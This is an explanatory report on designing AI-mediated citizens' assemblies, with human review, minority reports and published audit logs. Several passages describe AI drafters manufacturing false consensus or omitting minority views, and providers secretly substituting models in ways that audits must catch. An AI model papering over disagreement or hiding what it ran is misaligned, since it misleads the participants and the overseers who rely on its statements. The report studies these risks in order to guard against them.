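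Two-sided formats can also make an uneven question look even. If five surveys find that the old building is unsafe and one contractor disagrees, a debate gives each position half the space. Irving and colleagues' original design avoided this by letting both agents argue for the same answer, but later experiments usually assigned opposite sides. In the assembly, an advocate should be free to concede a point, and the text should show how much evidence supports each side. A two-sided debate can leave out a third option, too. If only housing and the park have advocates, the clinic is missing again. Allowing an advocate for every group of 20 signatories gives up to five sides, but means more reading.

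Finally, rival drafts can form a majority cycle, just as housing, the park and the clinic did. With blocs of 34, 33 and 33, housing won when the park was on the ballot, and the clinic won when the park was left off. A supplier that ran two of the three mediators could therefore make its housing draft win by also submitting a losing draft for the park. No supplier should enter more than one draft in the same vote, and the assembly has to set the counting rule and the tie-break before any mediator starts writing.

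### Reporting that there is no agreement

A drafter that must always produce a joint statement is likely to do so even if it has to write something nobody could object to. Researchers who work with groups of AI agents have started to define agreement more strictly. The scoring instructions in *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) count a negotiation as unresolved if one agent gave in unwillingly or the two agreed only on vague principles. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) uses a similar check on AI medical panels and fails an agent that sides with one of two contradictory findings without acknowledging the other.

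An assembly could apply both tests to its drafter. "The site should serve the whole community" would not count as agreement, because it rules nothing out. If a bloc said the joint statement omitted its objection, the drafter would have to restore the objection or report that the question is unresolved.

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats disagreement as one of its results. The system takes a policy scenario and creates AI personas, each with a demographic identity and a system of values. The personas make proposals and attack one another's arguments, and each objection has to quote the argument it attacks. The system then assesses each proposal against several standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. If the personas do not converge, it reports their positions and reasons instead of choosing a winner.

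An assembly would need to change KITA AI's rule that an unanswered objection counts as conceded, because a position can be weakened when its persona argues badly. Residents should be able to answer for themselves before anyone records a concession. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give no figures on how well the system performs, and they point out that a voice missing from the initial set of personas cannot be recovered later.

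A simulated persona, such as a 70-year-old who needs a clinic, is a language model's guess at what such a person might say. It has no stake in the outcome and is not a participant. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that their system's results are not consultations with the population and carry the biases of the underlying models. Before the assembly meets, personas may help by suggesting frames the organiser has overlooked. The rule for an organiser's seed statements should apply to these suggestions too, and no count of support should include a persona.

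## Having people review AI-generated options and statements

Rival mediators can all leave the same point out of their drafts, and a person who has read the residents' opinions may notice the omission. But reading takes time, people tend to approve machine-generated text, and a reviewer who can remove drafts gains some of the control over the agenda that the assembly tried to take from the mediator.

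### Where a reviewer can step in

There are four points between drafting and voting at which a person can intervene.

| What the reviewer does | What this can catch | What power it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the pool of candidate drafts | An option that no draft proposes | Removing an option before residents see it |
| Checks the chosen draft against the opinions | Views that the draft omits or makes up | Little, if the reviewer can only report faults |
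| Edits the chosen draft | Slanted or unclear wording | Changing what the group appears to say |
| Holds the draft back | Private information, abuse, a made-up quotation | A veto, unless there is a time limit |

A missing position is the hardest fault to see, because every sentence in the draft may be true. If four participants want housing and one wants a clinic, "we support new homes on the site" reads well but leaves out the clinic. The reviewer should therefore read the five opinions and list their positions before opening the draft.

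Invented positions are easier to find, because the reviewer can check the draft against what residents wrote. If it claims that residents would accept a higher council tax, at least one of them should have written something like that. Loaded wording often becomes noticeable when the reviewer moves it to the other option. Housing supporters may not notice the slant in "much-needed homes or a clinic", but they would probably object to "homes or a much-needed clinic". To find merged issues, the reviewer can ask whether anyone might want one half of a sentence without the other. For example, "We support affordable flats with health services on site" merges two issues, because someone might want the flats without the health services.

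The record of each edit should include the text before and after, the reviewer's name and bloc, the time, the fault being corrected, the opinion the correction relies on, and whether the participants at the table accepted the edit. "Improved clarity" is not an adequate reason, since it could describe almost any change.

### How much there is to read

Suppose the mediator writes 32 candidate drafts for each of the 20 tables in each of two rounds, for a total of 1,280 texts on a single question. At two minutes per text, one reviewer would need about 43 hours to read them all, and eight questions would take about 341 hours.

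If the software selects one statement per table in each round, a reviewer can read the 40 selected statements in 80 minutes, but won't see the 1,240 drafts that the software discarded. The software could have written 200 drafts in favour of a clinic and discarded them all, and the 40 selected statements might still look fine.

Even 80 minutes is optimistic unless the reviewer already knows the opinions. Five opinions of up to 200 words each take about five minutes to read, so reading them for all 20 tables could add 100 minutes.

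A random sample is a cheaper way to check the discarded drafts. If 5% of the texts are faulty, the chance that a sample of 59 includes at least one faulty text is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{59} \approx 0.95$$

Reading 59 randomly chosen drafts takes just under two hours. Taking three from each of the 20 tables, 60 in all, is slightly better. One table's 64 drafts are exactly 5% of the total, and if a fault spoiled every draft at one table, this sample would be certain to include three of them. If faults are spread evenly across the tables, it detects them about as well as a fully random sample.

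If the reviewer finds no faults in a sample of 59 texts, the share of faulty texts is probably below 5%, which could still mean 60 faulty texts. If the reviewer finds one fault, the true share could be as high as about 8%, and someone should read the rest of that table's drafts, which takes another two hours.

Sampling can't directly reveal a missing position, because a position is missing only if it appears in none of the drafts. A reviewer can search all 1,280 texts for "clinic", "doctor" and "nurse" in seconds. The reviewer can also compare the sample with the winners. If 12 of the 60 sampled drafts propose a clinic but none of the 40 winners does, the selection stage has removed the proposal. Residents may have disliked those drafts, so the next step is to read the opinions at the tables concerned.

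### Reviewers who approve too easily

All these figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, makes that unlikely. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, distinguishes two kinds of error. People can accept something false that the machine produced, or fail to notice a problem that the machine missed. Reviewers of a group statement could therefore approve an invented position or fail to notice that a real one is missing.

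Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers make these errors with an AI mediator's statements, so an organiser has to measure it. One way is to plant ten texts with known faults in the reviewer's pile and remove them before anything reaches the residents. If the reviewer catches seven, a true fault rate of 5% looks like 3.5%, and the sample has to grow from 59 texts to 85. If the reviewer catches five, it has to grow to 119. Ten planted texts would expose a reviewer who approves everything, but they give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, since a reviewer who catches seven might catch anywhere from 35% to 93% of faults in the long run.

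Counting reviewers' edits is a weaker check than planting faults in the drafts. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* uses edit counts to study behaviour, instead of asking people how much they trust AI text. But a reviewer who changes nothing may be careless or may have received good drafts, and only by planting faults can we tell which.

Reviewers can also be too harsh on AI-generated text. The same study cites experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated. The organiser should therefore remove the labels and mix the mediator's drafts with texts that residents wrote.

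### Putting people at the tables instead

A city could have its volunteers facilitate discussions instead of reviewing drafts. The experiment in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* gives some idea of what the city would gain. In it, 281 groups of five strangers had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The facts each person had favoured one city, but the group's combined facts favoured another. Some groups had no help, some saw a message asking them to share information, and others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or a language model (GPT-4o).

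Groups with the AI brought up 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the AI groups, 47% of the human-facilitated groups and 39% of the groups with no help. The AI called on people in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

The extra facts didn't lead to better decisions. The best city won in 23% of groups with an AI facilitator, 30% with a human facilitator and 31% with none, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Córdova and colleagues found better decisions with an AI facilitator, but their groups were smaller and their model posted only when it predicted that a message would help. The AI in this study posted every 90 seconds, and its messages averaged 79 words, against nine for the human facilitators. Participants rated the AI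 as more distracting, although neither facilitator scored badly.

The human facilitators were ordinary participants with written instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how professionals would do. The study found that American professionals typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, so 20 tables over a weekend would cost $60,000 to $120,000. If a city can only get untrained volunteers, this experiment gives it little reason to think they would draw people out better than software does, though they may be more useful as reviewers.

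### The Waves trial in Camden

Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes the first trial of Waves, a method for large online consultations. The think tank Demos and its partners ran the trial in the London borough of Camden between September 2025 and March 2026. More than 1,200 residents wrote down what would matter most to them if they or someone they loved needed care. A broadly representative panel of 41 then met online to learn about the subject, discuss the public's priorities and suggest actions. Over 550 residents commented on the findings, and 30 of the panel returned to agree on what they expected from the council, the government and others.

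Waves did not test the kind of human review that the hospital assembly needs, because no AI mediator wrote the final statements. It did show what staff had to do when a council relied on several new tools at once.

Demos had hoped that technology could reduce the need for facilitators. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by a member of the Demos team, compares discussions led by a trained facilitator with ones that participants mostly ran themselves, while software nudged anyone who hadn't spoken. Some of the self-run groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Between 83% and 93% of participants said they could share their views in the self-run sessions, yet several found 10 to 15 minutes too long, which the writer says is rare with a trained facilitator. The comparison is an organiser's impression and was not randomised.

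Camden Council's verdict in July 2026 was less favourable. The discussion platform, PSi, still needed some human facilitation, and staff had to check its AI analysis by hand. PSi also handled long lists badly. The panel had to rank 71 ideas in four ten-minute rounds, with the least popular dropping out each time, so some people may never have discussed some of the ideas. The council called the ranking premature and used Zoom alone for the final phase.

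Miller, who co-directs Waves, writes in *Digital Democracy* that it is designed to rank statements by bridging, meaning their appeal across opposed groups. Council staff also decided not to use the predicted votes and consensus analysis offered by Remesh, which the trial used for its surveys, because of "unresolved technical queries with the provider". That was probably sensible, since a false consensus could have misdirected everything that followed. But readers can't tell from this reason what was wrong, or whether other councils should worry about it too.

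In *We Care* (2026), its report to the cabinet, Camden Council still prefers in-person or hybrid events to fully online ones. It plans to look for tools that are open-source, customisable and tested with users where possible.

### When the reviewer sets the agenda

The main objection to human review is that it may only shift control of the agenda from the software to a person. In the assembly with blocs of 34, 33 and 33, housing wins when residents rank all three options, but the clinic wins if the park is left out. A reviewer who wants the clinic could therefore get it by rejecting every draft about the park as "unclear". An AI mediator might also leave out the park by accident, but a reviewer who lives nearby may have a reason to do it deliberately.

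Camden's staff had this kind of influence, although nothing suggests that they misused it. According to Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), the report on the trial's findings, the project team cut 142 proposed actions to 71 by removing repetition. The council also wrote a short description of each of the ten themes drawn from the public's answers. One reads, "Care and support should reflect personal identity, culture and background." The report quotes a panel member repeating this sentence almost word for word and then agreeing with it. Residents were there to discuss the themes, so this doesn't prove that the wording changed anyone's mind, but the council's own summary became evidence of what residents think. Another participant complained that the categories were "a bit fuzzy around the edges".

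One reply is to use reviewers from opposed blocs, since each has a reason to look for slants the others would overlook. If two reviewers each catch 70% of faults and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 91%. In the hospital assembly, all three blocs need a reviewer, because housing and park supporters could otherwise agree to drop the clinic. Any one reviewer should be able to report a fault, but blocking a text should require all three. Even then, perhaps nobody will raise a concern that no bloc shares, such as ambulance access.

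Another reply is to let reviewers flag a fault without rewriting the text. In an attached note of up to 30 words, the reviewer names the fault and quotes the opinion or phrase concerned, and the people at the table decide what to do. If a position is missing from the whole pool, the reviewer can request a draft that expresses it, as long as a resident held that position. Reviewers should not be able to remove a draft just because they think it is weak.

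Concerns that reviewers raise are easily lost, however. During the Camden trial, voluntary organisations reviewed the interim findings and said these gave too little weight to prevention and early support. One participant also pointed out that safeguarding, the protection of vulnerable adults from abuse and neglect, was not clearly named. Staff turned the organisations' comments into questions for the panel. Camden Council's list of five points that the organisations wanted residents to consider includes prevention but not safeguarding. In its final text, the panel asks people to take preventive action and the council to give advice on prevention. According to the July cabinet report, safeguarding had not come through strongly in the results.

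The panel might have ignored safeguarding even if staff had put it on the list. A flag should still get a written answer, so that the person who raised it can see whether it reached the residents. The record therefore has to include rejected flags as well as accepted edits.

The third reply is to let participants approve every edit. Camden's panel could amend the final texts before voting on them, and it had set its own consensus threshold of 73%. Each of the five sets of expectations received between 83% and 97% support, and 93% of participants said the outcome fairly reflected their discussions. The weak point was time, as the panel had 12 hours for 28 expectations, including learning time, and some groups could not finish refining their wording.

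The hospital assembly could save time by voting only on disputed edits. Residents would see the old and new wording side by side, and if anyone at the table objected to the change, both versions would go into the final ranking. Under the Schulze method, including both versions would not split the vote between them.

The rules for holding back a text should be stricter, because a delay can decide an issue. Reviewers should hold back a text only if it contains private information, abuse or a made-up quotation. If they haven't agreed within ten minutes, staff should black out the disputed words and release the rest. If nobody has had time to check a text, it should be marked as unreviewed and sent to the table.

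### What review costs

Three reviewers for every two tables would require 30 people, and a city that can find that many could instead put a volunteer chair at every table. Tables could review one another with fewer extra people. Each table reads a neighbouring table's opinions, with names removed, and then that table's draft, which takes about seven minutes in the first round and two in the second.

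With random seating, just over six in ten tables would include at least one member of each of the three blocs. A bloc missing from a table could send a member from another table. Review would add nine minutes to each 45-minute issue, so the assembly would get through six issues in six hours instead of eight. Reviewing only the issues that are close after a first private vote would save some of that time.

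Exchanging drafts takes nine minutes whether there are 20 tables or 200, because people at all the tables read at the same time. With 200 tables, a central reviewer would have to read 400 selected statements, which would take more than 13 hours, or 12,800 candidate statements, which would take 427 hours.

The sample of 59 doesn't have to grow with the assembly, but it protects each table less well in a larger one. With 200 tables, one table's drafts are 0.5% of the total, and if all of them were faulty, a random sample of 59 would include one only 26% of the time. The same problem arises if the organiser spreads one sample over the whole weekend. The sample would still be large enough to judge the mediator's work overall, but it would include only about seven texts on each of the eight issues, too few to conclude that the mediator's work on the clinic was sound.

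Full review can also use up the time the software saves. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) reports that an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse a public consultation in Cambridge. If a city's staff would need 80 hours to do such work by hand, the tool would save 40, but reading all 1,280 drafts for one question would take 43 hours.

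## Guaranteeing minority reports and channels for dissent

A minority report is a dissenting text that the organiser must publish with the group statement once a set number of participants support it. A single statement for 100 people has to give most of its space to what most of them think. Even if a reviewer can confirm that it mentions the clinic, the residents who want the clinic may still feel that it does not represent their views.

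### How well summaries cover minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset of people's opinions and their ratings of AI-written summaries. For each of ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, and five language models summarised these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary, partly on how well it reflected that opinion. The researchers trained a small model to predict such ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

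The models' overall scores were close, from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. With every model, the summaries reflected the people who said their view differed less well than everyone else. On tariffs, the gap was as large as 0.08, or about 0.6 points on the human raters' five-point scale. On how AI had changed people's lives, it was about 0.02.

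The same pattern appeared across all ten questions when software picked out the opinions most unlike the rest. These scored 0.036 lower on average, while randomly chosen opinions scored only 0.001 lower. The comparison rules out chance, but some of the gap comes from the method, since a short summary will usually cover an unusual opinion less well than a common one.

These minority scores are the trained model's predictions rather than people's ratings, and the correlation between the two was about 0.48. For general-purpose language models, the correlation never exceeded 0.4, so an organiser who asks a chatbot whether a summary is fair to the minority will get an unreliable assessment.

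The paper also lists order bias as a problem, but its own test found that, for two models, a comment's position in a list of up to 1,000 had no consistent effect on how well the summary reflected it. Shuffling residents' opinions before each draft is still a sensible precaution.

### Why a proportional text can still leave people out

The Habermas Machine seems to have done better. Tessler and colleagues report that its first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to the number of people who held them, and that its statements after the critiques gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. According to Chooi and colleagues, the researchers measured this by using software to convert each text into numbers that represent its meaning, then estimating which mixture of the group's opinions best reproduced the winning statement. They defined the majority and minority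 by whether people agreed or disagreed with the original question.

Both findings can be true because they are based on different measures. Suppose four people at a table want housing and one wants a clinic. A proportional statement gives the clinic supporter's opinion a fifth of the weight. If each person then rates how well the statement reflects her view, the clinic supporter will probably give the lowest rating. DeliberationBank would record a gap even though the weighting was proportional. Closing the gap would mean giving the clinic as much space as housing, which would exaggerate its support.

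The Habermas Machine also worked with smaller groups, of up to five people, and received their critiques, while the DeliberationBank models summarised as many as 1,000 opinions with no feedback. People who dislike a draft probably have more to say about it, which may be why the critiques helped minorities.

Chooi and colleagues point out that the Habermas Machine's result is also an average. If half the groups gave their lone dissenter 40% of the weight and the other half gave theirs none, the average would still be a proportional 20%.

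A group statement can't easily be proportional and also express a minority's view fully. With a separate report, the minority can make its own case while the group statement stays proportional.

### Precedents from courts and citizens' panels

Courts differ on whether to publish dissent. Under Article 57 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, any judge may deliver a separate opinion when a judgment is not unanimous, so even a lone dissenter can explain their disagreement in their own words. The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes a single judgment with no dissents and keeps its deliberations secret. This practice makes rulings clearer and protects judges from governments that might not reappoint them, but outsiders cannot tell how close a decision was.

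Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review gave panels of randomly selected voters several days to study a ballot measure and write a statement for the official voters' pamphlet. In 2010, 21 of the 24 panellists opposed a measure on mandatory prison sentences and three supported it. Each side wrote its own statement, and the pamphlet printed both with the number of panellists behind each. In France's citizens' convention on the end of life, which ended in 2023, about three-quarters of the 184 members voted to allow some form of assisted dying. The final report also set out the opponents' arguments.

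In Oregon, three people were enough to write a minority report, and they did not need the other side's approval. Voters could also see from the printed numbers how small the minority was.

### Rules for a minority report

The hospital assembly could use these rules:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who can start a report? | Any resident, on any decision, once the vote has closed |
| How much support does it need? | Five signatures |
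| How long can it be? | Ten words for each signature |
| Who writes it? | The signatories, with a mediator's help if they want it |
| Who approves the wording? | The signatories, because only signatures on the final text count |
| Where does it appear? | Directly after the group statement, with the number of people behind each text |

The length rule adapts an idea from *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), which treats the words in a published document as a budget that belongs equally to everyone. If the assembly allows 1,000 words per decision, each of the 100 residents has ten, which she can give either to the group statement or to one report. Twenty residents can therefore publish 200 words. Five can publish 50, which is enough for one objection and a reason. A bloc gains no space by splitting into smaller groups.

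Boehmer and colleagues show why equal space would mislead readers. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, two statements of the same length make the split look even. Under their rule, the nine would get 90% of the words.

A minority report needs only five signatures, compared with 20 for a place on the issue list, because a report takes up none of the time set aside for decisions. A threshold of 20 would limit each decision to five reports, but a group of 19 could not publish anything. A threshold of five would allow up to 20 reports, with a combined length of no more than 1,000 words. Groups of fewer than five could add a one-line reservation to an anonymous list, and a resident who objects to a single clause could challenge that clause instead.

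The signatories should show their report to the group statement's supporters before publication. The supporters may then correct the group statement or withdraw a claim the report has refuted, but they may not edit the report.

Minority reports come too late to change a decision, so residents also need a way to dissent earlier. After each draft, the mediator should ask each resident privately what they could not accept and why. The Habermas Machine's critique round does roughly this.

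If nobody uses the 45-minute slot reserved for late issues, it would be long enough to write the minority reports. Otherwise, the assembly has to extend the day or drop one of its eight issues.

### Finding a minority that is scattered across the room

Signature rules depend on like-minded people being able to find one another. Suppose 20 of the 100 residents want a clinic and the organiser seats everyone at random at tables of five. Each supporter has a 42% chance of being the only one at her table. If she is, she may conclude that nobody else wants a clinic and never start a report.

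An algorithm can look for such groups. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, describe a method that uses a language model to write several statements instead of one, so that a large enough group with similar views is represented. With 100 people and five statements, a group is large enough if it has 20 members. The method works as follows:

1. The software looks for the statement that 20 people can rate most highly, judged by the lowest rating among those 20.
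2. It adds this statement to the list, matches it to those 20 people and sets them aside.
3. It repeats the search among the other 80, and continues until it has five statements.

The condition that the list must meet is called balanced justified representation. Let $n$ be the number of people, $k$ the number of statements, and $u_i(\alpha)$ the rating that person $i$ would give statement $\alpha$. It must be possible to match each person $i$ to a statement $\omega(i)$ on the list, with $n/k$ people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group $S$, possible statement $\alpha$ and rating $\theta$ satisfy all three of these conditions:

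$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \ \text{ for all } i \in S, \qquad u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \ \text{ for all } i \in S$$

For example, there must be no group of 20 or more people who would all rate some unwritten statement 5 or higher but who all rate their assigned statements below 5.

The proof starts with any group of 20 people who would all give some statement at least a 5. Until the software sets one of them aside, it can still choose that statement for all 20, so any statement it does choose must get at least a 5 from each of the 20 people it sets aside. The first member of the group to be set aside therefore gets a statement that she rates 5 or higher.

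This guarantee is weaker than one that entitles a group of 20 to a statement. The condition holds as soon as one of the 20 is satisfied, because the other 19 are too few to have a claim. In a group of 25, at least six must be satisfied, and in a group of 39, at least 20. If one of 20 clinic supporters is equally happy with a statement about housing, and the software matches her to it, the other 19 could end up with statements that never mention a clinic.

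Matching equal numbers of people to each statement also matters. Hafid and colleagues note that the older condition lacks this requirement, so two very popular opinions might be enough to satisfy it for a list of seven. The other five places could then go to any opinions.

### How far to trust the predictions

The guarantee assumes that the model predicts every person's rating perfectly and always finds the best possible statement. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o's predictions in a survey about abortion policy. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

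The participants spent a median of 26 minutes answering questions, rated five example statements and explained their ratings. Residents who write only a short paragraph would give the model much less information, so its predictions would probably be worse.

Boehmer and colleagues calculated how errors weaken the guarantee in their own version of the method. Suppose each prediction may be wrong by up to one point, and the model sometimes finds a statement with only 80% of the support that the best one would have. If it makes no other mistakes, the guarantee covers groups of 25 instead of 20, and everyone in such a group could still end up with a statement they rate two points below one they could have had. They proved that no method with equally inaccurate predictions can guarantee a smaller loss in ratings. The average error of 0.93 can't replace the one point here, because the theorem requires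 a limit on the largest error.

Fish and colleagues used their method to draw five statements from 100 Americans' opinions on abortion, showed them to 100 other people, and then matched 20 of those people to each statement. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o wrote five statements from a single prompt, 78 said the same, so the more elaborate method was only modestly better.

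The researchers also looked for groups that the lists had neglected. They used the same three conditions to test whether many people would have preferred a statement from the other list. The largest such group had five people for the researchers' own list and nine for the single-prompt list, both well below 20. This check could not detect a group whose ideal statement was on neither list.

Boehmer and colleagues tested their version on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. With their version, 5% to 19% of the alternative statements tested would have revealed a neglected group, compared with 13% to 65% when GPT-4o wrote the list from one prompt. However, GPT-4o also supplied the ratings, using a separate prompt, and no participant saw the statements.

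For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a rule of "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the generated ones, and they would adopt the generated list only if no participant's statement revealed a neglected group. The assembly could instead use the list only as a starting point. The mediator would circulate five statements after the vote, and residents could sign one, rewrite it or write their own. A statement that nobody signed would be dropped, so a wrong prediction would do little harm.

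### Protecting minorities when there is only one text

Some assemblies will publish only one statement, perhaps because the council has asked for a single recommendation. Chooi and colleagues propose a rule for this case, the proportional veto core, which gives each group blocking power in proportion to its size. A group $T$ can block a statement if all its members prefer every draft in some set $S$ to that statement, and

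$$\text{share of all drafts in } S > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n}$$

Suppose 30 of the 100 residents want a clinic. To block a draft, they must all prefer more than 70% of the drafts to it, which means at least 23 of the 32. If 24 drafts include a clinic, and all 30 residents prefer each of these to any draft without one, they can block the other eight.

The veto rule gives small groups strong protection against extreme statements. Suppose 99 drafts are neutral and interchangeable, and one insults a small minority. If 51 of the 100 residents slightly prefer the insulting draft, the Schulze method elects it. Under the veto rule, any two residents who like it least can block it, because they prefer 99% of the drafts to it and a group of two can block a draft if it prefers more than 98% of the drafts.

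But the rule gives the mediator another kind of power over the agenda. If the mediator includes a clinic in only ten of the 32 drafts, the 30 clinic supporters can no longer block a draft just because it leaves the clinic out. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. In a simulation with AI-generated preferences, they found that the Schulze method could choose statements that substantial minorities would have blocked.

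Blocking also has a greater downside than publishing a report, because it can stop something that most people want. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the veto rule so that a minority's blocking power depends on how many people approve of the option it wants to stop. An assembly that gives minorities a veto should adjust its rule similarly, so that blocking a plan with 90 supporters is harder than blocking one with 52.

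Another approach builds fairness into how the statement is generated. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) proposes a method that produces a lottery over possible statements. No group could use its proportional share of influence to get a different lottery that all its members prefer. The lottery is fair before the draw, but the assembly still publishes only one statement, so a minority that loses the draw has no published statement of its views.

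### Why the minority has to approve its own report

A "Minority view" paragraph added by the mediator that wrote the group statement would only be the mediator's description of the minority. It would be quicker to produce, but the same errors could affect both texts. If the reward model was wrong about what clinic supporters wanted when it chose the group statement, it would probably be wrong again when it chose their report.

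Language models also tend to leave out arguments from experience. *DOCKET* (2026) compares human-written and model-written comments on proposed US regulations. About 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and only 0.8% of the models' claims came from experience. The paper warns that a summary built this way would tell an agency "what the median lawyer would have said". For the hospital site, a model might write that the consultation gave too little weight to health services, while a resident might write that she takes two buses to dialysis three times a week.

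The mediator would also have to decide who the minority is. Suppose the assembly votes for housing and 35 residents object, 20 because they want a clinic and 15 because they want no building at all. The mediator could write a single paragraph reporting that "35 residents had concerns about the balance of uses on the site". This would be true, but it would leave out that they want incompatible things, and probably none of the 35 would sign it.

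Residents can still use software to help them write, including a mediator that works only for their bloc, as long as they can reject any sentence. The organiser should also label each report by its number of signatories instead of a name such as "the clinic supporters". Otherwise, five people could publish a weak case in the name of 20.

### What minority reports cost

The most obvious drawback of a minority report is a less clear mandate. If housing wins by 54 votes to 46, a council that never wanted to build it can use the minority report as an excuse. Printing the vote count limits this, and any summary or press release that quotes the group statement should include the count too. Even without a minority report, the 46 opponents might still object at the planning stage, when changes cost more. No published trial seems to have tested how a minority report affects what a council does after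 an AI-mediated assembly.

A bloc might also threaten a dissent to win concessions. Opening reports only after the vote makes the threat harder to organise but doesn't prevent it, since a bloc can still announce its intentions beforehand. Some of these threats may be useful. If housing supporters add a weekly doctor's surgery to avoid a dissent from 20 people, the assembly may have found a compromise it had missed. A threat does more damage when the group makes its statement vague to keep everyone's support. Supporters should therefore be free to keep their wording and accept the dissent.

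Many small reports can make the important ones hard to find. Even with the word limit, eight decisions could produce 8,000 words, or about 40 minutes of reading. The reports should appear in order of signatures, starting with the most, so that a reader who stops early has seen the ones with the most support.

Protecting dissenters from exposure is harder. At a table of five, publishing a report by the only person who disagreed would reveal her view to the other four, even if she had shared it privately with the mediator. Reports should therefore come from the whole assembly, never from a single table. Staff can check the signatures and publish only the number.

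Even five unnamed signatories may be recognisable in a small town, especially if the report includes the personal detail that makes it convincing, such as one signatory's two-bus journey to dialysis. Signatories should be able to see the exact text before they sign and withdraw their story or signature at any time before publication. If a withdrawal leaves only four signatures, the organiser should give the group a short time to find a fifth, without revealing who withdrew.

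## Publishing prompts, model versions and logs

Outsiders can learn from a minority report that 20 residents rejected the group statement, but not whether the mediator discarded every draft those residents would have liked, or whether someone changed its instructions on Saturday night. They need the mediator's records to check either of these.

### What an outsider needs to see

An audit log is a time-stamped record of what went into the mediator, what came out and what people changed. For a mediator built like the Habermas Machine, it should contain:

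| Record | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before anyone's opinion) | Whether the instructions favoured an option or a type of argument |
| Exact model version | Whether it is the version that passed the steering test |
| Sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the wording is | How much the output would vary between runs |
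| Inputs exactly as the model received them | Whether the software shortened, translated or lost an opinion |
| Every candidate draft | Whether the mediator never wrote a draft for an option, or wrote one and discarded it |
| Predicted rankings | Whether the simulated elections picked the right winners |
| Human edits, with the text before and after | Who changed the wording, and why |
| Timestamps and run numbers | Whether anyone reran the mediator until it produced something they liked |

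Published logs should include the exact text the model received, as well as the opinions residents typed. If the software cuts every opinion off at 150 words, and a resident asks for a nurse in the last sentence of a longer one, only the log of the model's input will show that the model never received her request.

Anyone with the predicted rankings and a short program can recount the simulated elections without AI, because the Schulze method always produces the same winner from the same ballots, apart from ties. They can also compare the predictions for the four finalists with the rankings that residents then gave. If the predictions ordered pairs of statements correctly 80% of the time for housing supporters but only 60% for clinic supporters, the clinic supporters' simulated ballots were less reliable.

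The log should number every run of the mediator, including those whose output nobody used, because an operator can rerun it in private until it produces the framing they want. If a flattering description of housing appears in 1% of runs, the operator has an even chance of getting one within 69 attempts.

### Proving that the prompt stayed the same

An organiser could rewrite the prompt on Saturday night and later publish Friday's version. A cryptographic hash prevents this. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. The organiser can use it as follows:

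1. On Friday, put the prompt, model version and settings in one file, and add a long random string.
2. Compute the file's hash and print it on the information sheet that every resident receives.
3. After the assembly, publish the file, including the random string.
4. Anyone can then compute the hash of the published file and compare it with the one on the sheet.

In the notation of *IMMACULATE* (2026), a paper on auditing AI services, the printed string is

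$$c = \mathrm{Hash}(m \,\|\, r)$$

where $m$ is the original text, $r$ is the random string, and the bars mean that one follows the other. This commitment is binding, because nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash. Even an organiser who wrote both versions in advance would have to try about $2^{128}$ texts, which would take roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion per second. It is also hiding, because the hash gives away nothing about the prompt. Without the random string, a resident who had guessed everything except which of 50 phrases describes the site could compute all 50 hashes and see which one matched.

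ForkLog's *Expert* reports that Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, has suggested something similar for prediction markets, where people bet on events and sometimes dispute the outcome. Under his proposal, published on the website of the investor a16z crypto, whoever opens a market commits to the exact model and prompt that will judge the result, and traders can read both before they bet.

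A dishonest organiser could still post hashes of 20 prompts in different places and later point to the most convenient one, so only the hash on the residents' sheets should count. A bigger problem is that the hash proves only that the prompt existed on Friday, not that the mediator used it.

This is hard to prove when the model runs on a company's servers. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing, such as substituting a smaller model or reusing the answer to a similar request. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, cites an audit of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of the services tested failed a check of the model's identity.

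Guan proposes that the provider sign a statement tying each request to its output, with further signed receipts if an intermediary rewrites either. This would suit a city whose supplier runs the mediator on another company's model. But Guan acknowledges that the signature would not prove which model ran or rule out a hidden prompt. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes signatures that tie an output to the model, the system prompt and a hash of each person's private input. Such guarantees can rely on special hardware, which is fast but has to be trusted, or on mathematical proofs, which are stronger but, according to *IMMACULATE*, require much more computation.

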